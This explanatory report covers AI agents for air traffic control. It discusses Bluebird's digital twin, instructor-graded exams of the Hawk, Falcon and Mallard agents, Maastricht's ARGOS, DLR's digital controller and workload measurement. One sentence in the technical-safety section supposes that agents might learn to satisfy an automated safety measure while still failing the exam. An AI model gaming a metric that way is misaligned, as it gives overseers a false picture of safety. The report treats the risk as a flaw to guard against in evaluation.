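In Project Bluebird, a British research programme, instructors who normally examine trainee controllers watched AI agents handle simulated traffic and graded the agents. The partners are NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. According to NATS's *Project Bluebird*, more than 40 specialists work on the programme, which receives money from NATS and the government's research funder.

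NATS initially described the goal as the world's first AI system to control a section of airspace in live trials. It now describes agents that could advise controllers. Karp and Iannotta report in Aerospace America that the partners wanted to see how far they could get with an autonomous controller. They planned to then step back to nearer-term uses such as decision support, because they expected regulators to take a very long time to approve an autonomous system.

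### The digital twin

A recording of real traffic can't respond to an agent's instructions, so the project built a digital twin, a computer model that draws on data from the real airspace. It covers the 32 basic sectors of en-route airspace that NATS controls from its London centre at Swanwick. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes how the twin combines recorded and simulated flight. The records go back to 2016 and include more than 20 million flights, with radar positions about every six seconds and the clearances that controllers gave.

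A researcher chooses one or more sectors for the agent to control. Aircraft elsewhere follow their recorded tracks. When an aircraft enters one of the agent's sectors, the software starts to simulate its flight, because the rest of the recorded track depended on a human controller's instructions. The agent can give 11 kinds of clearance, and a simulated pilot carries them out after a delay. The agent receives only the wind forecast, while the aircraft fly in a "true" wind that may differ.

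The usual way to simulate a climb or descent is with EUROCONTROL's Base of Aircraft Data (BADA), which calculates the rate of climb from an aircraft's energy. Leaving out a temperature correction, the formula is

rate of climb = f × (T − D) × V / (m × g)

where T is thrust, D drag, V true airspeed, m mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. The factor f is the share of the spare power that goes into gaining height instead of speed. If the other terms stay the same, an aircraft 10% heavier than expected climbs at about 1,820 feet a minute instead of 2,000. BADA gives a single answer for each aircraft type, so it cannot show such differences between flights.

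Bluebird keeps the energy formula but replaces some of the fixed inputs with curves learned from radar records. For a descent, drag at height h becomes

D(h) = μ(h) + α₁φ₁(h) + α₂φ₂(h) + …

Here μ is the average curve for the aircraft type, and each φ is a typical way in which real flights depart from it. The software draws the weights α at random from a distribution fitted to past flights, and does the same for airspeed. Two Boeing 737s with identical clearances will therefore descend differently, but both descents will still satisfy the energy formula. Setting all the weights to zero gives a single best prediction, which an agent or a controller could use for planning.

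Pepper and colleagues compared this best prediction with a week of real descents by Boeing 737-800s. Its average error was 566 feet a minute in rate of descent, against 1,009 for BADA, and 17 knots in airspeed, against 23. The comparison may make the new model look more accurate than it is, because the week fell within the model's training period, which *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) gives as three months of 2019. An error of 566 feet a minute is also still large, since if it lasted for two minutes, the aircraft would be more than 1,000 feet from its predicted height.

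A realistic spread of behaviour matters as much as a good average when training an agent. The simulated 737s took about as long to descend as the real ones, with a typical mismatch of 32 seconds between the two distributions. The twin still leaves out holding patterns, simplifies the lower airspace around London's airports, and requires researchers to set up emergencies by hand. Keane and colleagues do not yet claim to have shown that the twin is accurate enough for its intended uses, but their paper sets out the evidence they would need.

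### Machine Basic Training

All new NATS area controllers take a five-month course called Area Basic. Besides classroom teaching, they work through about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector, Medway, with an instructor beside them and a pseudo-pilot on the radio. They must pass a final set of exercises to go on to advanced training. Over a year of workshops with controllers and instructors, Carvell and colleagues adapted the course for software and named the result Machine Basic Training.

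The college grades trainees on six competencies, of which the agents' exam covers four:

| Competency | What the instructor looks for | In the agents' exam? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Separation that holds even if the controller says nothing more | Yes |
| Controlling | Accurate headings and timely climbs and descents | Yes |
| Planning | Early plans that allow for later traffic | Yes |
| Coordination | Aircraft leave at the agreed place and level | Partly, because the agreements are set in advance |
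| Communication | Correct radio phrases and good use of the frequency | No |
| Human factors | Attitude to training and recovery from mistakes | No |

An agent sends clearances through a software connection, so it never has to understand a pilot's accent or notice a wrong reply. The simulator also fills in the flight strips. The exam is therefore easier than a trainee's, but it is far more demanding than most research simulations. An agent has to climb and descend aircraft, keep them apart and inside the sector, and deliver them correctly to the next sector.

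Developers can run the practice exercises as often as they like, but the exam exercises stay hidden from them. Each agent works three 30-minute exam exercises. An instructor watches, writes a report and marks each competency as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved. A separate certified assessor then reads all the reports and grades each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate has to be satisfactory in every competency to pass, but there is no fixed pass mark. A small isolated error will probably not fail a candidate, though a repeated flaw in technique may.

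The exercises had to pose the same problems in the twin as in the college. Carvell and colleagues therefore fed trainees' recorded clearances into the twin and compared the resulting flight paths with the originals. In the three exam exercises, the average errors were about a quarter of a mile or less horizontally and under 40 feet vertically. Up to 8% of aircraft in an exercise deviated by more than 2.5 miles or 500 feet, the limits instructors had suggested, and the team checked by hand that this had not created or removed a conflict.

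### Whether instructors agree on the grades

An exam that relies on judgement is useful only if different instructors give similar grades. Carvell and colleagues tested whether they do, using 19 half-hour runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. At least seven instructors graded each run independently.

Two statistics measure how similarly the instructors ranked the runs. The Spearman correlation compares two instructors and is 1 if they put the runs in the same order and about 0 if their orders are unrelated. Its average over all pairs was 0.59. Kendall's W measures agreement across the whole group on a scale from 0 to 1, and was 0.64. The two results count as one piece of evidence, because the average Spearman correlation among m instructors is (mW − 1)/(m − 1), which is 0.58 for seven instructors and a W of 0.64.

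When the researchers shuffled the scores at random many times, the agreement was always much lower, so chance does not explain it. The instructors also graded agents about as consistently as they graded people, even though an agent's odd-looking solutions might have led them to disagree.

Still, 0.59 is a moderate correlation. Two instructors could easily disagree about which of two similar runs was better, so a change of one grade in a single run means little. The college reduces this problem by using three runs and a separate assessor, who can see from the written reports why an instructor took marks off.

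### Hawk and Falcon

The first two candidates use very different methods. Hawk follows a decision tree that its developers built from interviews with experts, training materials and instructors' comments on practice runs. One set of rules keeps aircraft safe and resolves conflicts, and another shortens routes and gets aircraft to their cruising levels sooner. If two aircraft have to swap levels, for example, Hawk can turn them onto headings that keep them apart while one climbs and the other descends.

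Falcon is an optimiser that represents each aircraft's plan as a series of points with a level at each. A method called CMA-ES generates a batch of slightly different plans, scores them for safety and efficiency, and produces the next batch around the best ones. After many rounds, the plans converge on a solution that also meets the agreed exit conditions.

Both agents failed in January 2025. Carvell and colleagues report a second attempt, in August, by a revised version of Hawk:

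| Agent and exam | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Hawk, January | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Hawk, August | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory |

Falcon passed coordination because its developers required every plan to meet the exit conditions. But it tended to choose highly optimised paths over the orderly, repeatable methods that the college teaches. Hawk scored better than Falcon on controlling in the January runs because its rules came from controllers, but not well enough to satisfy the assessor.

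Hawk's developers learned what to fix from the written reports. In January, three aircraft had missed their exit levels, one by so much that it affected two other sectors. The assessor noted that Hawk had not sent that aircraft round in a circle to gain height. The developers gave exit levels a higher priority, and in August every aircraft reached its exit level. They also changed the rules so that Hawk found conflicts earlier and moved aircraft into position before they needed to climb or descend.

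Hawk may have improved partly because the exam was familiar. Carvell and colleagues describe only one set of three exam exercises, so Hawk may have faced the same ones in August, after its developers had read detailed criticism of its first attempt. Pepper and colleagues describe the August result as close to a pass, which is generous by the college's standards because the remaining failure was in safety.

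In *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview published by CANSO, the trade body for air navigation service providers, Richard Cannon of NATS gives another reason for the January failures. The team had to limit how far ahead one agent planned so it could keep up with the exam in real time, and its long-term planning suffered. Cannon blames limited processing power and considers the design sound. A faster computer would allow longer plans, but a long plan can still depend on instructions that the agent has yet to give.

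### Safe by luck and safe by design

That dependence was the main fault the instructors found. The assessor reported that Falcon had no losses of separation in any exercise, but that in several situations "safety was not ensured". Hawk also kept its aircraft apart throughout one set of exercises, but the assessor counted six failures to ensure separation and one unsafe clearance, which Hawk made safe only by adding headings afterwards.

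An example shows the difference. Aircraft A is flying west at 32,000 feet. Aircraft B is 40 nautical miles away, flying straight towards it at 30,000 feet, and needs to climb to 34,000. Both are flying at 480 knots, so they close at 16 miles a minute and will be 5 miles apart in 2 minutes 11 seconds. By then, B must be at 33,000 feet or higher.

If B climbs at 1,500 feet a minute, it will reach 33,000 feet in two minutes. An agent that relies on this prediction can clear B to climb at once, with 11 seconds to spare. But if B climbs at only 1,200 feet a minute, it will be 625 feet above A when they come within 5 miles. Even at 1,500 feet a minute, B will reach 33,000 feet too late if the pilot takes 15 seconds to begin the climb.

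The agent could instead turn both aircraft 10 degrees to the right, which makes them pass almost 7 miles apart whatever B's height. The order of the instructions then matters:

| What the agent does | If all goes as predicted | If B climbs slowly and the radio fails after the first step |
|---|---|---|
| Clears B to 34,000 feet and gives no headings | Separation kept | Separation lost |
| Clears B to 34,000 feet, then turns both aircraft 30 seconds later | Separation kept | Separation lost |
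| Turns both aircraft, then clears B to 34,000 feet | Separation kept | Separation kept, if both turns got through |
| Clears B to 31,000 feet until the aircraft have passed | Separation kept | Separation kept |

A program that counts losses of separation would give all four methods a perfect score. An instructor would fail the first two, and the second resembles the unsafe clearance in the assessor's report on Hawk. The college's simulated aircraft also have fixed performance, without the random variation in the twin's model of real traffic. An agent that predicts their climbs accurately can therefore use very thin margins in every exercise without ever losing separation.

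The same fault could go unnoticed in many reported success rates for conflict-resolution software, which usually count only losses of separation or near misses. The twin now calculates a measure called technical safety, meant to detect such cases automatically. It projects each aircraft's last clearance forward with wide allowances for error and checks whether the aircraft would stay apart without further instructions. If its results match instructors' judgements, developers could use it to test an agent over thousands of hours. Otherwise, agents might learn to satisfy the measure and still fail the exam. The training penalty that Carvell and colleagues used with action stacking is based on a similar idea.

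### Mallard and its simulated futures

A later agent, Mallard, makes this check part of every decision. Kent and colleagues designed it for "systemised" airspace, where aircraft follow fixed satellite-navigation routes and controllers seldom need to give headings. Each route has a lane 3.5 miles to either side of its centre line, so the two lanes are 7 miles apart. Under the navigation standard, each aircraft stays within a mile of its lane, so aircraft in opposite lanes are at least 5 miles apart even if both drift inwards. An aircraft in a lane is only 3.5 miles from the centre line, so when two aircraft approach each other head-on, Mallard has to move both.

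Every few seconds, Mallard goes through the same steps:

1. It makes an ideal plan for each aircraft in the sector or due within 15 minutes, as if there were no other traffic.
2. It simulates the next hour under several conditions, one of which is a loss of radio contact.
3. It takes the earliest conflict and classifies it by the aircraft's vertical movement, relative direction and relative speed.
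4. It tries the first solution on a ranked list for that kind of conflict, such as a change of lane or level, and simulates the whole sector again.
5. If another conflict remains, it tries to solve that one too. After three changes without a safe plan, it goes back and tries the next solution on the list.

Mallard accepts the first complete plan that passes, even if a shorter route exists. With five possible solutions to each conflict, it might have to simulate 155 plans (5 + 25 + 125), each under several conditions. Fixed lanes keep the list of solutions short enough for this to be practical. If no plan passes, Mallard sends the two aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts a human controller. The developers count this as a failure.

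Mallard also ties later instructions to the positions of the aircraft rather than to fixed times. For example, a plan might return an aircraft to its route once it is more than 5 miles past the other one. If the wind slows both aircraft, the instruction comes later.

In the earlier example, the simulation without radio contact would rule out a climb that needed a heading 30 seconds later. Mallard therefore directly addresses the fault that made Hawk and Falcon fail, but it has not yet taken the full exam. Controllers who went through its logic found it broadly familiar, and in early tests on a few simple exercises it resolved conflicts without causing new ones. Mallard needs airspace with suitable lanes, so in storms that force aircraft off their routes, Kent and colleagues would hand control back to people or to another tool.

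### What controllers wanted explained

Bluebird's researchers have also studied how controllers decide whether to trust a tool. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, argue that research on trustworthy AI usually overlooks how people decide what to trust in their everyday work. At NATS, controllers work in "watches" of about 15 people who regularly share shifts. One controller told the Warwick professor whose interviews appeared in Stuff that the whole system improves when controllers know and trust their colleagues.

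Another controller could imagine an AI agent as a "secondary controller" whose suggestions a person would accept or decline, as long as it could show why each was a good idea. The professor found controllers cautiously optimistic. One saw an advantage in an agent's ability to consider a flight's whole route, whereas a tactical controller deals with one sector.

One simple proposal for explaining the agent's clearances is to circle, on the display, the other aircraft that influenced each decision. A controller can then see at a glance whether the agent considered the right traffic, without reading a decision tree. The display can also draw the agent's planned route for each aircraft and mark where it intends to give instructions.

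*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) reports how controllers responded to these displays when they watched Hawk and Falcon. They found Hawk generally easy to follow and liked seeing immediately which aircraft were relevant. They also found Falcon's complete plans useful, but one controller called them "a lot to interpret".

A clear display did not make up for poor controlling. Hawk kept one aircraft on an assigned heading when a competent controller would have let it return to its own route. The controllers could see what Hawk was doing but could not understand why, and they called its approach "over controlling". One said that when an agent fails to make an early plan for a pair of aircraft, "you become a lot more negative", and that the feeling builds up.

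Controllers can therefore lose trust in an agent that has caused no loss of separation. Sometimes the reason is a difference in style, as when MAHALO's controllers disliked a safety margin wider than their own. But a college instructor would also mark down a missing early plan, so the controllers' growing distrust was partly a sound judgement of the agent's competence. A display that hid the missing plan might have won more trust, but it would have made the controllers worse at judging the agent.

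### The live shadow trial

The project's most ambitious planned test was a shadow trial on live traffic. Silicon UK's *UK Researchers Develop Train AI To Aid Air-Traffic Controllers* reported that Bluebird would end in 2026 and aimed to compare agents' decisions with controllers' in real time. Under the plan Karp and Iannotta describe, a one-way link would carry flight data out of the Swanwick operations room, and an agent would instruct copies of the aircraft in the digital twin.

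The team had already rehearsed with recorded traffic. An agent controlled the London Middle sector, between 20,000 and 30,000 feet, while human controllers handled the sector above it and then commented on the agent's work. The Turing Institute called the results "promising", but Karp and Iannotta give no figures.

In January 2026, Keane and colleagues wrote that the project had recently gained access to live data and still aimed to hold the trial. Neither NATS, in an article about the project's awards two months later, nor the Warwick professor, in August, mentioned the trial. As of early December 2026, the partners do not appear to have published results from a live trial. It may have taken place without a public report, but there is no public evidence of how a Bluebird agent performs with live traffic.

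Even a successful trial would be hard to interpret, because the simulated traffic soon stops matching the real traffic. If the agent turns an aircraft flying at 480 knots by 20 degrees and the human controller does not, the simulated aircraft will be about 14 miles from the real one after five minutes. The agent and the controller are then solving different problems. Researchers could still compare total delay, fuel or the number of instructions, or ask instructors to grade the agent as they did in the exam.

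Other parts of the project are closer to practical use. Researchers have used the twin to develop forecasts of how demanding a sector's traffic will be. Pepper and colleagues planned to release an open version of the twin in April 2026, which would let other groups test their agents without NATS's confidential exercises. NATS (2026) reports that it used BLADE, a platform that grew out of Bluebird and uses the twin's technology, in its autumn 2025 assessments of trainee controllers.

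## Handing routine flights to the machine: Maastricht's ARGOS and DLR's digital controller

Bluebird's agents have to deal with every flight in their sector, but EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre wants to start with the routine ones. Its prototype, ARGOS (ATC Real Ground-breaking Operational System), would control these entirely and leave the others to the tactical controller. DLR, the German Aerospace Center, is developing a "digital controller" that shares a sector with one person.

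### Two paths to full automation

In 2017 a study at Maastricht found that the centre had no systematic plan for automation and that problems grew as it automated more. EUROCONTROL's *OPS & Automation Strategy* (2019) sets out two paths. On Path A, the provider gradually automates more of every task, for all flights. Controllers first get better tools, but eventually the machine makes most of the decisions and people monitor it, a stage EUROCONTROL considered unavoidable on this path. On Path B, the provider fully automates simple traffic first, then widens the range of traffic it automates. Maastricht chose Path B.

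*Flight-Based Control Allocation* (de Rooij, Tisza and Borst, 2024) points out that carmakers have made similar choices. Tesla has gradually added functions to a system that assists the driver. Waymo's cars drive themselves, but only within set areas and in suitable weather.

The two paths save the controller's time in different ways. On Path A, the controller has to check the machine's proposals, which can take nearly as long as finding a solution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that solving a conflict takes 20 seconds and checking a proposed solution takes 15. In an hour with 40 conflicts, advice on all of them saves 200 seconds. Software that resolves half the conflicts itself saves 400 seconds, provided the controller doesn't have to watch it.

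Path B also needs enough routine flights. EUROCONTROL reports that 80% of Maastricht's traffic is climbing or descending, but a flight that climbs in one sector may cruise through the next. In a traffic sample that TU Delft used for two of Maastricht's sectors, 67 of 104 flights entered and left at the same level.

### How ARGOS picks a clearance

The project began with the idea of a system that could control traffic between 1 and 3 a.m. For each flight, ARGOS first tries a direct route to the point where the aircraft leaves the sector. It tries to climb the aircraft to its exit level as early as possible, or start its descent as late as possible, because jets generally burn less fuel at high altitude. It also has to keep the aircraft inside the sector and order flights that leave by the same point.

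Every solution must be free of conflicts, and the required gap depends on how far ahead the software is looking. Hendrickx, in *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*, gives larger gaps for the 2023 version than EUROCONTROL gave in 2019:

| Time ahead | Required gap, 2019 | Required gap, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 5 nautical miles | 5 nautical miles |
| 1 minute | 5.5 | 6 |
| 8 minutes | 6.5 | 8 |

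The gap needs to grow because errors in predicted speed add up over time. If two aircraft each fly 10 knots faster or slower than predicted, they can be 2.7 miles closer together than predicted after eight minutes. The extra 3 miles in the 2023 version would just cover that difference. After one minute, the same errors amount to only a third of a mile, and the rest of the extra mile could cover a late response. An aircraft at 480 knots flies two-thirds of a mile in five seconds.

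Because the required gap grows with how far ahead the software checks, its result for the same two aircraft can change as they get closer. If the requirement increases evenly between one and eight minutes, two aircraft that will pass 7 miles apart fail to meet it eight minutes ahead but meet it at four and a half. Small changes in the wind forecast could also make a solution unacceptable and then acceptable again. Maastricht therefore requires stable solutions, so that a pilot does not receive one instruction and then its opposite.

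These are hand-written rules, but Maastricht also planned to use machine learning to predict climb rates and speeds, taking account of the aircraft type, airline, airports and temperature. The 2019 design also included a window for asking about the software's choices, such as why a flight is on a heading instead of a direct route, or what rate of climb the software assumed.

### Checking that the aircraft has the right instruction

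ARGOS would send clearances by datalink. A pilot's reply shows that the crew has received and accepted a message, but they may still enter the wrong level or route. The ground system would therefore compare each clearance with data that the aircraft sends back:

| Clearance | What the ground system checks |
|---|---|
| New level | The level the crew has selected |
| New route | The path predicted by the aircraft's flight computer |
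| New transponder code | The code the aircraft transmits |
| New radio frequency | Data that a newer datalink standard makes available |

The level check works like the alarm at Brest, but it cannot make the crew respond sooner. *Increased Safety Goes Hand in Hand with Higher Cost Efficiency* (Hunger, Böhm and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual datalink response time as two minutes, during which an aircraft at 480 knots flies 16 nautical miles. That delay is acceptable for a short cut or a planned climb, but an urgent turn still needs the radio.

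### Telling routine flights from complex ones

Maastricht calls a flight "basic" if it needs little attention, such as when an aircraft cruises high above most of the traffic. Flights that change level several times or may interact with several others are "non-basic". By 2019 the centre had run an experiment on the difference and trained a model to recognise basic flights, though the model needed more work.

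De Rooij's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control*, describes an experiment in which Maastricht controllers viewed snapshots of real traffic, each with one added flight, and rated that flight's complexity. They differed over flights in the middle of the range but reliably identified the simplest and the most complex. A provider could therefore give the software only the clearly simple flights, without adjusting the selection for each controller.

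The ratings depended mostly on how a flight might interact with others, so a flight in level cruise can still be complex if several others have to climb through its level. A flight's complexity can also change along its route. For example, a flight may need no further attention after a difficult climb.

### ARGOS in 2026

EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* describes a future system that would show the controller all the conflict-free solutions, propose the best ones and, in some conditions such as night traffic, carry them out itself. The project was still in development in mid-2026, when EUROCONTROL's *Provision of time-based support for the Human Machine Interface (HMI) Programmer services* (2026), a call for tenders that closed on 22 June, sought a programmer for the ARGOS controller display. As of early December, there is no public sign that ARGOS controls live traffic. The 2019 strategy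 planned a new way of working for December 2028, but Maastricht also has to settle certification and liability before then.

### Sharing a sector with automation at TU Delft

De Rooij and colleagues tested the idea behind ARGOS with six Maastricht controllers, who averaged about 15 years' experience. Each worked alone in a simulator for 90 minutes, with 15 to 30 aircraft at a time in two combined sectors. They could give any flight to the software and take it back whenever they liked.

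The software followed simple rules and could change only an aircraft's level. It kept its own flights apart, but the controller had to resolve any "mixed" conflict between an automated flight and one under human control. Colours on the radar screen suggested who should take each flight, and each controller had a different set of suggestions:

| Controller | Flights suggested for automation | Flight time the controller delegated |
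|---|---|---|
| 1 | Those changing level by more than 2,000 feet | 77% |
| 2 | Those changing level by 2,000 feet or less | 85% |
| 3 | Those entering through the Jever sector | 60% |
| 4 | Those entering through the Delta sector | 88% |
| 5 | None | 80% |
| 6 | All | 77% |

Controllers 5 and 6 received opposite suggestions but delegated almost the same share. Only controller 3 made much effort to follow the suggestions, after realising that they gave one whole sector to the software.

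One reason was that the software couldn't shorten a route. Controllers often took over a flight, gave it a shortcut and handed it back to the software, and many of these flights spent less than a minute under human control. The controllers therefore issued 51% of all clearances while controlling flights for only 23% of the flight time. This may explain why those who delegated more did not report a lower workload.

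The suggestions also ignored how flights affected one another. Controllers said the traffic around a flight was one of their main reasons for keeping or delegating it, because one automated aircraft among several under their own control added too much uncertainty. A sector with 20 aircraft has 190 pairs. If the software controls 10 of the aircraft, 100 pairs are mixed, with one aircraft under the software and the other under the controller. If it controls 16, there are still 64 mixed pairs. Most of these pairs will never come close to each other, but a good allocation would have either the software or the controller handle both aircraft in a likely conflict.

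Controllers also wanted to know where the software would start a climb or descent. Some took flights back shortly before a descent to avoid surprises, although they reported that the software seldom surprised them. Their trust was very low after ten minutes of training and largely recovered during the session, mainly because they saw the software perform well. But the simulation had no wind, radio calls or pilot delays, so the software had little chance to fail. With six people and one run each, the trial shows that experienced controllers can work this way, but not how much traffic they could handle.

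For the last experiment in the thesis, de Rooij improved the software's abilities and communication and compared two ways of allocating flights. Allocating them by their interactions was slightly more efficient than a simpler method based on traffic streams, and controllers preferred it. De Rooij concluded that the software should be able to give the same instructions as a controller and apply the same agreements with neighbouring sectors, which would reduce mixed conflicts.

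### From two controllers to one

DLR wants to let one person do the work of both the planner and the tactical controller. Providers already allow this when traffic is light, for example at night. *The Automation Evolves in CWP* (2022) proposed extending this practice with a digital colleague that would take over simple tasks.

DLR first tried giving a single controller better tools. In autumn 2023, Hunger and colleagues tested seven German and Austrian controllers in a simulated Maastricht sector. One person with six support tools worked the same traffic as a pair without them. The tools highlighted conflicts in the next five minutes, accepted conflict-free requests from neighbouring sectors and proposed new routes on request. The researchers used traffic at 40% and 80% of the sector's declared capacity, the most aircraft the provider allows in a given period. They analysed 47 minutes of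 each run:

| Average per run | Traffic | Pair | One controller with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses of separation | 40% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Losses of separation | 80% | 0.86 | 0 |
| Aircraft leaving at the wrong level | 40% | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| Aircraft leaving at the wrong level | 80% | 10.0 | 9.3 |
| Time spent speaking on the radio | 80% | 10.1 minutes | 55 seconds |

The single controllers had no losses of separation in 14 runs, while the pairs had seven in 11. The difference was not statistically significant, and it does not show that a second person makes a sector less safe. The single controllers could send common instructions to every aircraft by datalink, whereas the pairs relied on the radio. The simulated pilots also answered datalink messages about as quickly as speech, far faster than the two minutes Hunger and colleagues describe as usual. A fair test of staffing would give the pairs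 the same tools and datalink as the single controllers.

Wrong exit levels were common because the simulated pilots and neighbouring controllers deliberately did not point out mistakes. The differences between one controller and two were again too small to be significant. Hunger and colleagues suggest that in light traffic a planner might have caught some of the errors.

They calculate that one person handling 80% of a pair's traffic is 60% more productive than each member of the pair. But they also cite an assumption that adding a second controller raises a sector's capacity by 60%. On that assumption, one person without the tools could handle 62.5% of what a pair can, so the tools and datalink would raise one person's capacity by only 28%. The remaining 20% of the sector's traffic would still have to go elsewhere.

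### DLR's digital controller

The new tools also added to the controller's workload, which led DLR to develop a digital controller that sends clearances to aircraft itself, according to *Design and positioning of an HMI for cooperative working* by Böhm, Meier and colleagues. DLR calls it the Digital Interactive Radar Controller (DIRC), though some of its publications use "Reliable" instead of "Radar". DIRC controls the flights it can handle, and the human controls the rest.

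One proposed arrangement divides the sector by height. DIRC controls everything above 36,500 feet and refers any problem it cannot solve to the human controller. Controllers and other experts liked the clear division but thought it would make emergencies harder to handle, because the human controller might need to act quickly both above and below that height.

DLR's *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control* reports that European controllers using DIRC safely handled up to 125% of declared capacity in simulations. If a normal pair handles 100%, one controller with DIRC handled two and a half times as much traffic per person. That would be the largest gain of any single-sector aid described so far, apart from NASA's much more automated trials. But DLR's announcement does not give the number of controllers, their workload or how often the sector reached that level. Declared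 capacity also leaves room for storms and emergencies, so exceeding it in a planned simulation does not show that a provider could do so every day.

DIRC was part of DLR's *LOKI*, a project on cooperation between people and AI in aviation that began in April 2022. Controllers helped set DIRC's requirements in a 2022 workshop, and the design was checked against them in further workshops in 2023 and 2024, according to Bruder (2024), the project's scientific lead. According to DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026), the main finding is that controllers' and pilots' trust depends on clear information about what the system can and cannot do, suitable training and a gradual introduction, as well as on performance. The Delft trial supports the point about information, because its controllers wanted to see the software's plans even though its actions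 rarely surprised them.

### Complacency, lost awareness and fading skill

People who monitor reliable automation tend to check it less, which researchers call complacency. They can then lose track of the traffic and be unready to take over. Over time, they may also lose skills they no longer practise. Path B is supposed to avoid these problems by giving controllers some flights to handle themselves.

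The Delft trial suggests it does so only partly. All six controllers paid less attention to automated flights, although they knew they were still responsible for them. One learned of a mixed conflict only from the short-term conflict alert, and explained that the automated aircraft had emerged from "a sea of blue aircraft", blue being the colour for automation. This was the only such case in nine hours of simulation, so it can't give a reliable rate, but it happened with experienced controllers in fairly light traffic.

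Dealing with the software can also draw attention away from the traffic. Böhm and colleagues tested two displays for DIRC with four controllers and six other experts. Participants looked at a still picture of the traffic, answered a request from the digital controller, then looked at a changed version of the picture. The request took about 19 seconds. Participants noticed 67% of the changes with one display and 63% with the other. They noticed nearly all the changes after dealing with a conflict, but only about half after dealing with an emergency or a request for a short cut. The test didn't measure how many changes participants would notice without a request, so they may have missed some simply because those changes were hard to see.

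The evidence on fading skill is more indirect. De Rooij and colleagues write that controllers reported losing skills during the pandemic, when they had very little traffic. Hendrickx notes that work at Maastricht became boring then and that the centre used intensive simulator training to keep its controllers competent. Automating routine flights at normal traffic levels would leave controllers more to do than they had in the pandemic, so they would probably lose less skill.

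ARGOS should preserve the skills needed for complex traffic better than Path A would, because controllers would use them every day. At night, though, ARGOS might leave controllers nothing to practise on. Hendrickx expects automation to free more time for simulator training, which could make up for this if the centre uses the time that way.

ARGOS does less to preserve awareness. EUROCONTROL acknowledges that in basic traffic the controller would be "barely in the loop", but argues that controllers already do not follow every aircraft all the time and that ARGOS could bring them back in when necessary. This would work best if the software could also resolve conflicts between automated and manually controlled flights, as de Rooij and colleagues recommend. Otherwise, the controller has to keep watching the automated flights. But if the controller and the software can both act on the same conflict,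 each may respond to the other's move and create a new conflict.

DIRC is more demanding for the human controller, who has to control some flights and oversee the others without a planner to catch mistakes. Hunger and colleagues note that the workload of a controller working alone contributed to the 2002 Überlingen mid-air collision. DIRC can sound a tone when it needs help, but not for a problem it has failed to detect.

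When DIRC reaches its limits, it has to hand aircraft back to the controller. A student project at DLR, *Vergleich verschiedener Degradierungsverfahren hoher Automatisierungsstufen in der Flugsicherung* (Diedrich, 2026), compared ways of doing this in a workshop with air traffic experts. It recommends counting down to the handover and returning both aircraft in a conflict together, so that the controller can move either one. The experts saw no advantage in DIRC and the controller sharing control of one aircraft.

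Handing back one or two aircraft is much easier than handing back all of them. If DIRC failed completely at 125% of declared capacity, the human controller would have twice as much traffic as one person can handle unaided, which Hunger and colleagues cite as an assumed 62.5% of capacity. Even if the 2023 support tools kept working, they had been shown to work only up to 80%. NASA's concept had the same weakness.

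ARGOS would be much safer in this respect if Maastricht introduced it at night, when a controller would have few aircraft to take over. That advantage would shrink if the centre used the lower workload to give controllers larger or busier sectors, which de Rooij and colleagues describe as a possible next step.

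## Measuring and predicting controller workload

Whether one controller can safely take a larger sector depends on workload. Traffic usually exceeds what a controller can attend to well before it fills the sector's airspace. Air traffic service providers therefore set a limit for each sector, normally as a number of aircraft. When forecast traffic exceeds the limit, a supervisor can split the sector or flow managers can hold flights back.

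### Why the number of aircraft is a poor guide

Some aircraft take much more work than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each flight needs 60 seconds of routine work and each conflict another 60. If a share p of all pairs come into conflict, n flights in an hour take

W = 60n + 60p × n(n − 1)/2 seconds

If the provider wants controllers to be occupied for no more than 42 minutes in the hour, two sectors might compare like this:

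| Traffic | Pairs in conflict | Work with 30 flights | Most flights within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly level | 1% | 34 minutes | 35 |
| Mostly climbing and descending | 3% | 43 minutes | 29 |

A single limit of 32 flights would waste capacity in the first sector and overload the controller in the second. Providers set a separate limit for each sector, but the mix of traffic within a sector also changes from hour to hour.

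Existing forecasting tools try to account for complexity by counting climbing and descending aircraft, or by giving extra weight to busy routes. *Graph-based Complexity Forecasts in UK En Route Airspace Using Relevant Aircraft Interactions* (Henderson, De Ath and Pepper, 2026) points out that such tools overestimate complexity when a quiet sector has several aircraft on those routes. The tools also assume that aircraft follow their filed routes, although controllers often turn them or give them shortcuts.

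Workload depends on the controller as well as on the complexity of the traffic, so even a perfect description of the traffic would not fully predict it. The same twelve aircraft may be easy for a controller with 20 years in the sector and hard for one who qualified last month. Too little work is also a problem, because people make more mistakes when they have almost nothing to do.

### Asking the controller

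The simplest way to measure workload is to ask the controller. In Instantaneous Self-Assessment (ISA), a prompt appears every few minutes and the controller presses one of five buttons, from under-used to overloaded. The ratings show how workload rises and falls during a run, but responding to the prompt is a small extra task. An overloaded controller may answer late or not at all, so ratings tend to be missing when workload is highest. Controllers may also rate the same workload differently.

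NASA-TLX is a questionnaire that people fill in after the work, so it doesn't interrupt them. They rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration, and the ratings are combined into a score from 0 to 100. But this gives only one score for the whole run. If workload is 20 for five minutes, 40 for the next five and 90 for the last five, a controller who averages these accurately will give a score of 50. An aid that cuts workload in the last five minutes from 90 to 75 lowers the score by only 5 points, which a small trial could easily miss. People also tend to remember the peak and the end of an experience better than the rest, so their averages are unlikely to be accurate.

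### Radio time, clicks and eye movements

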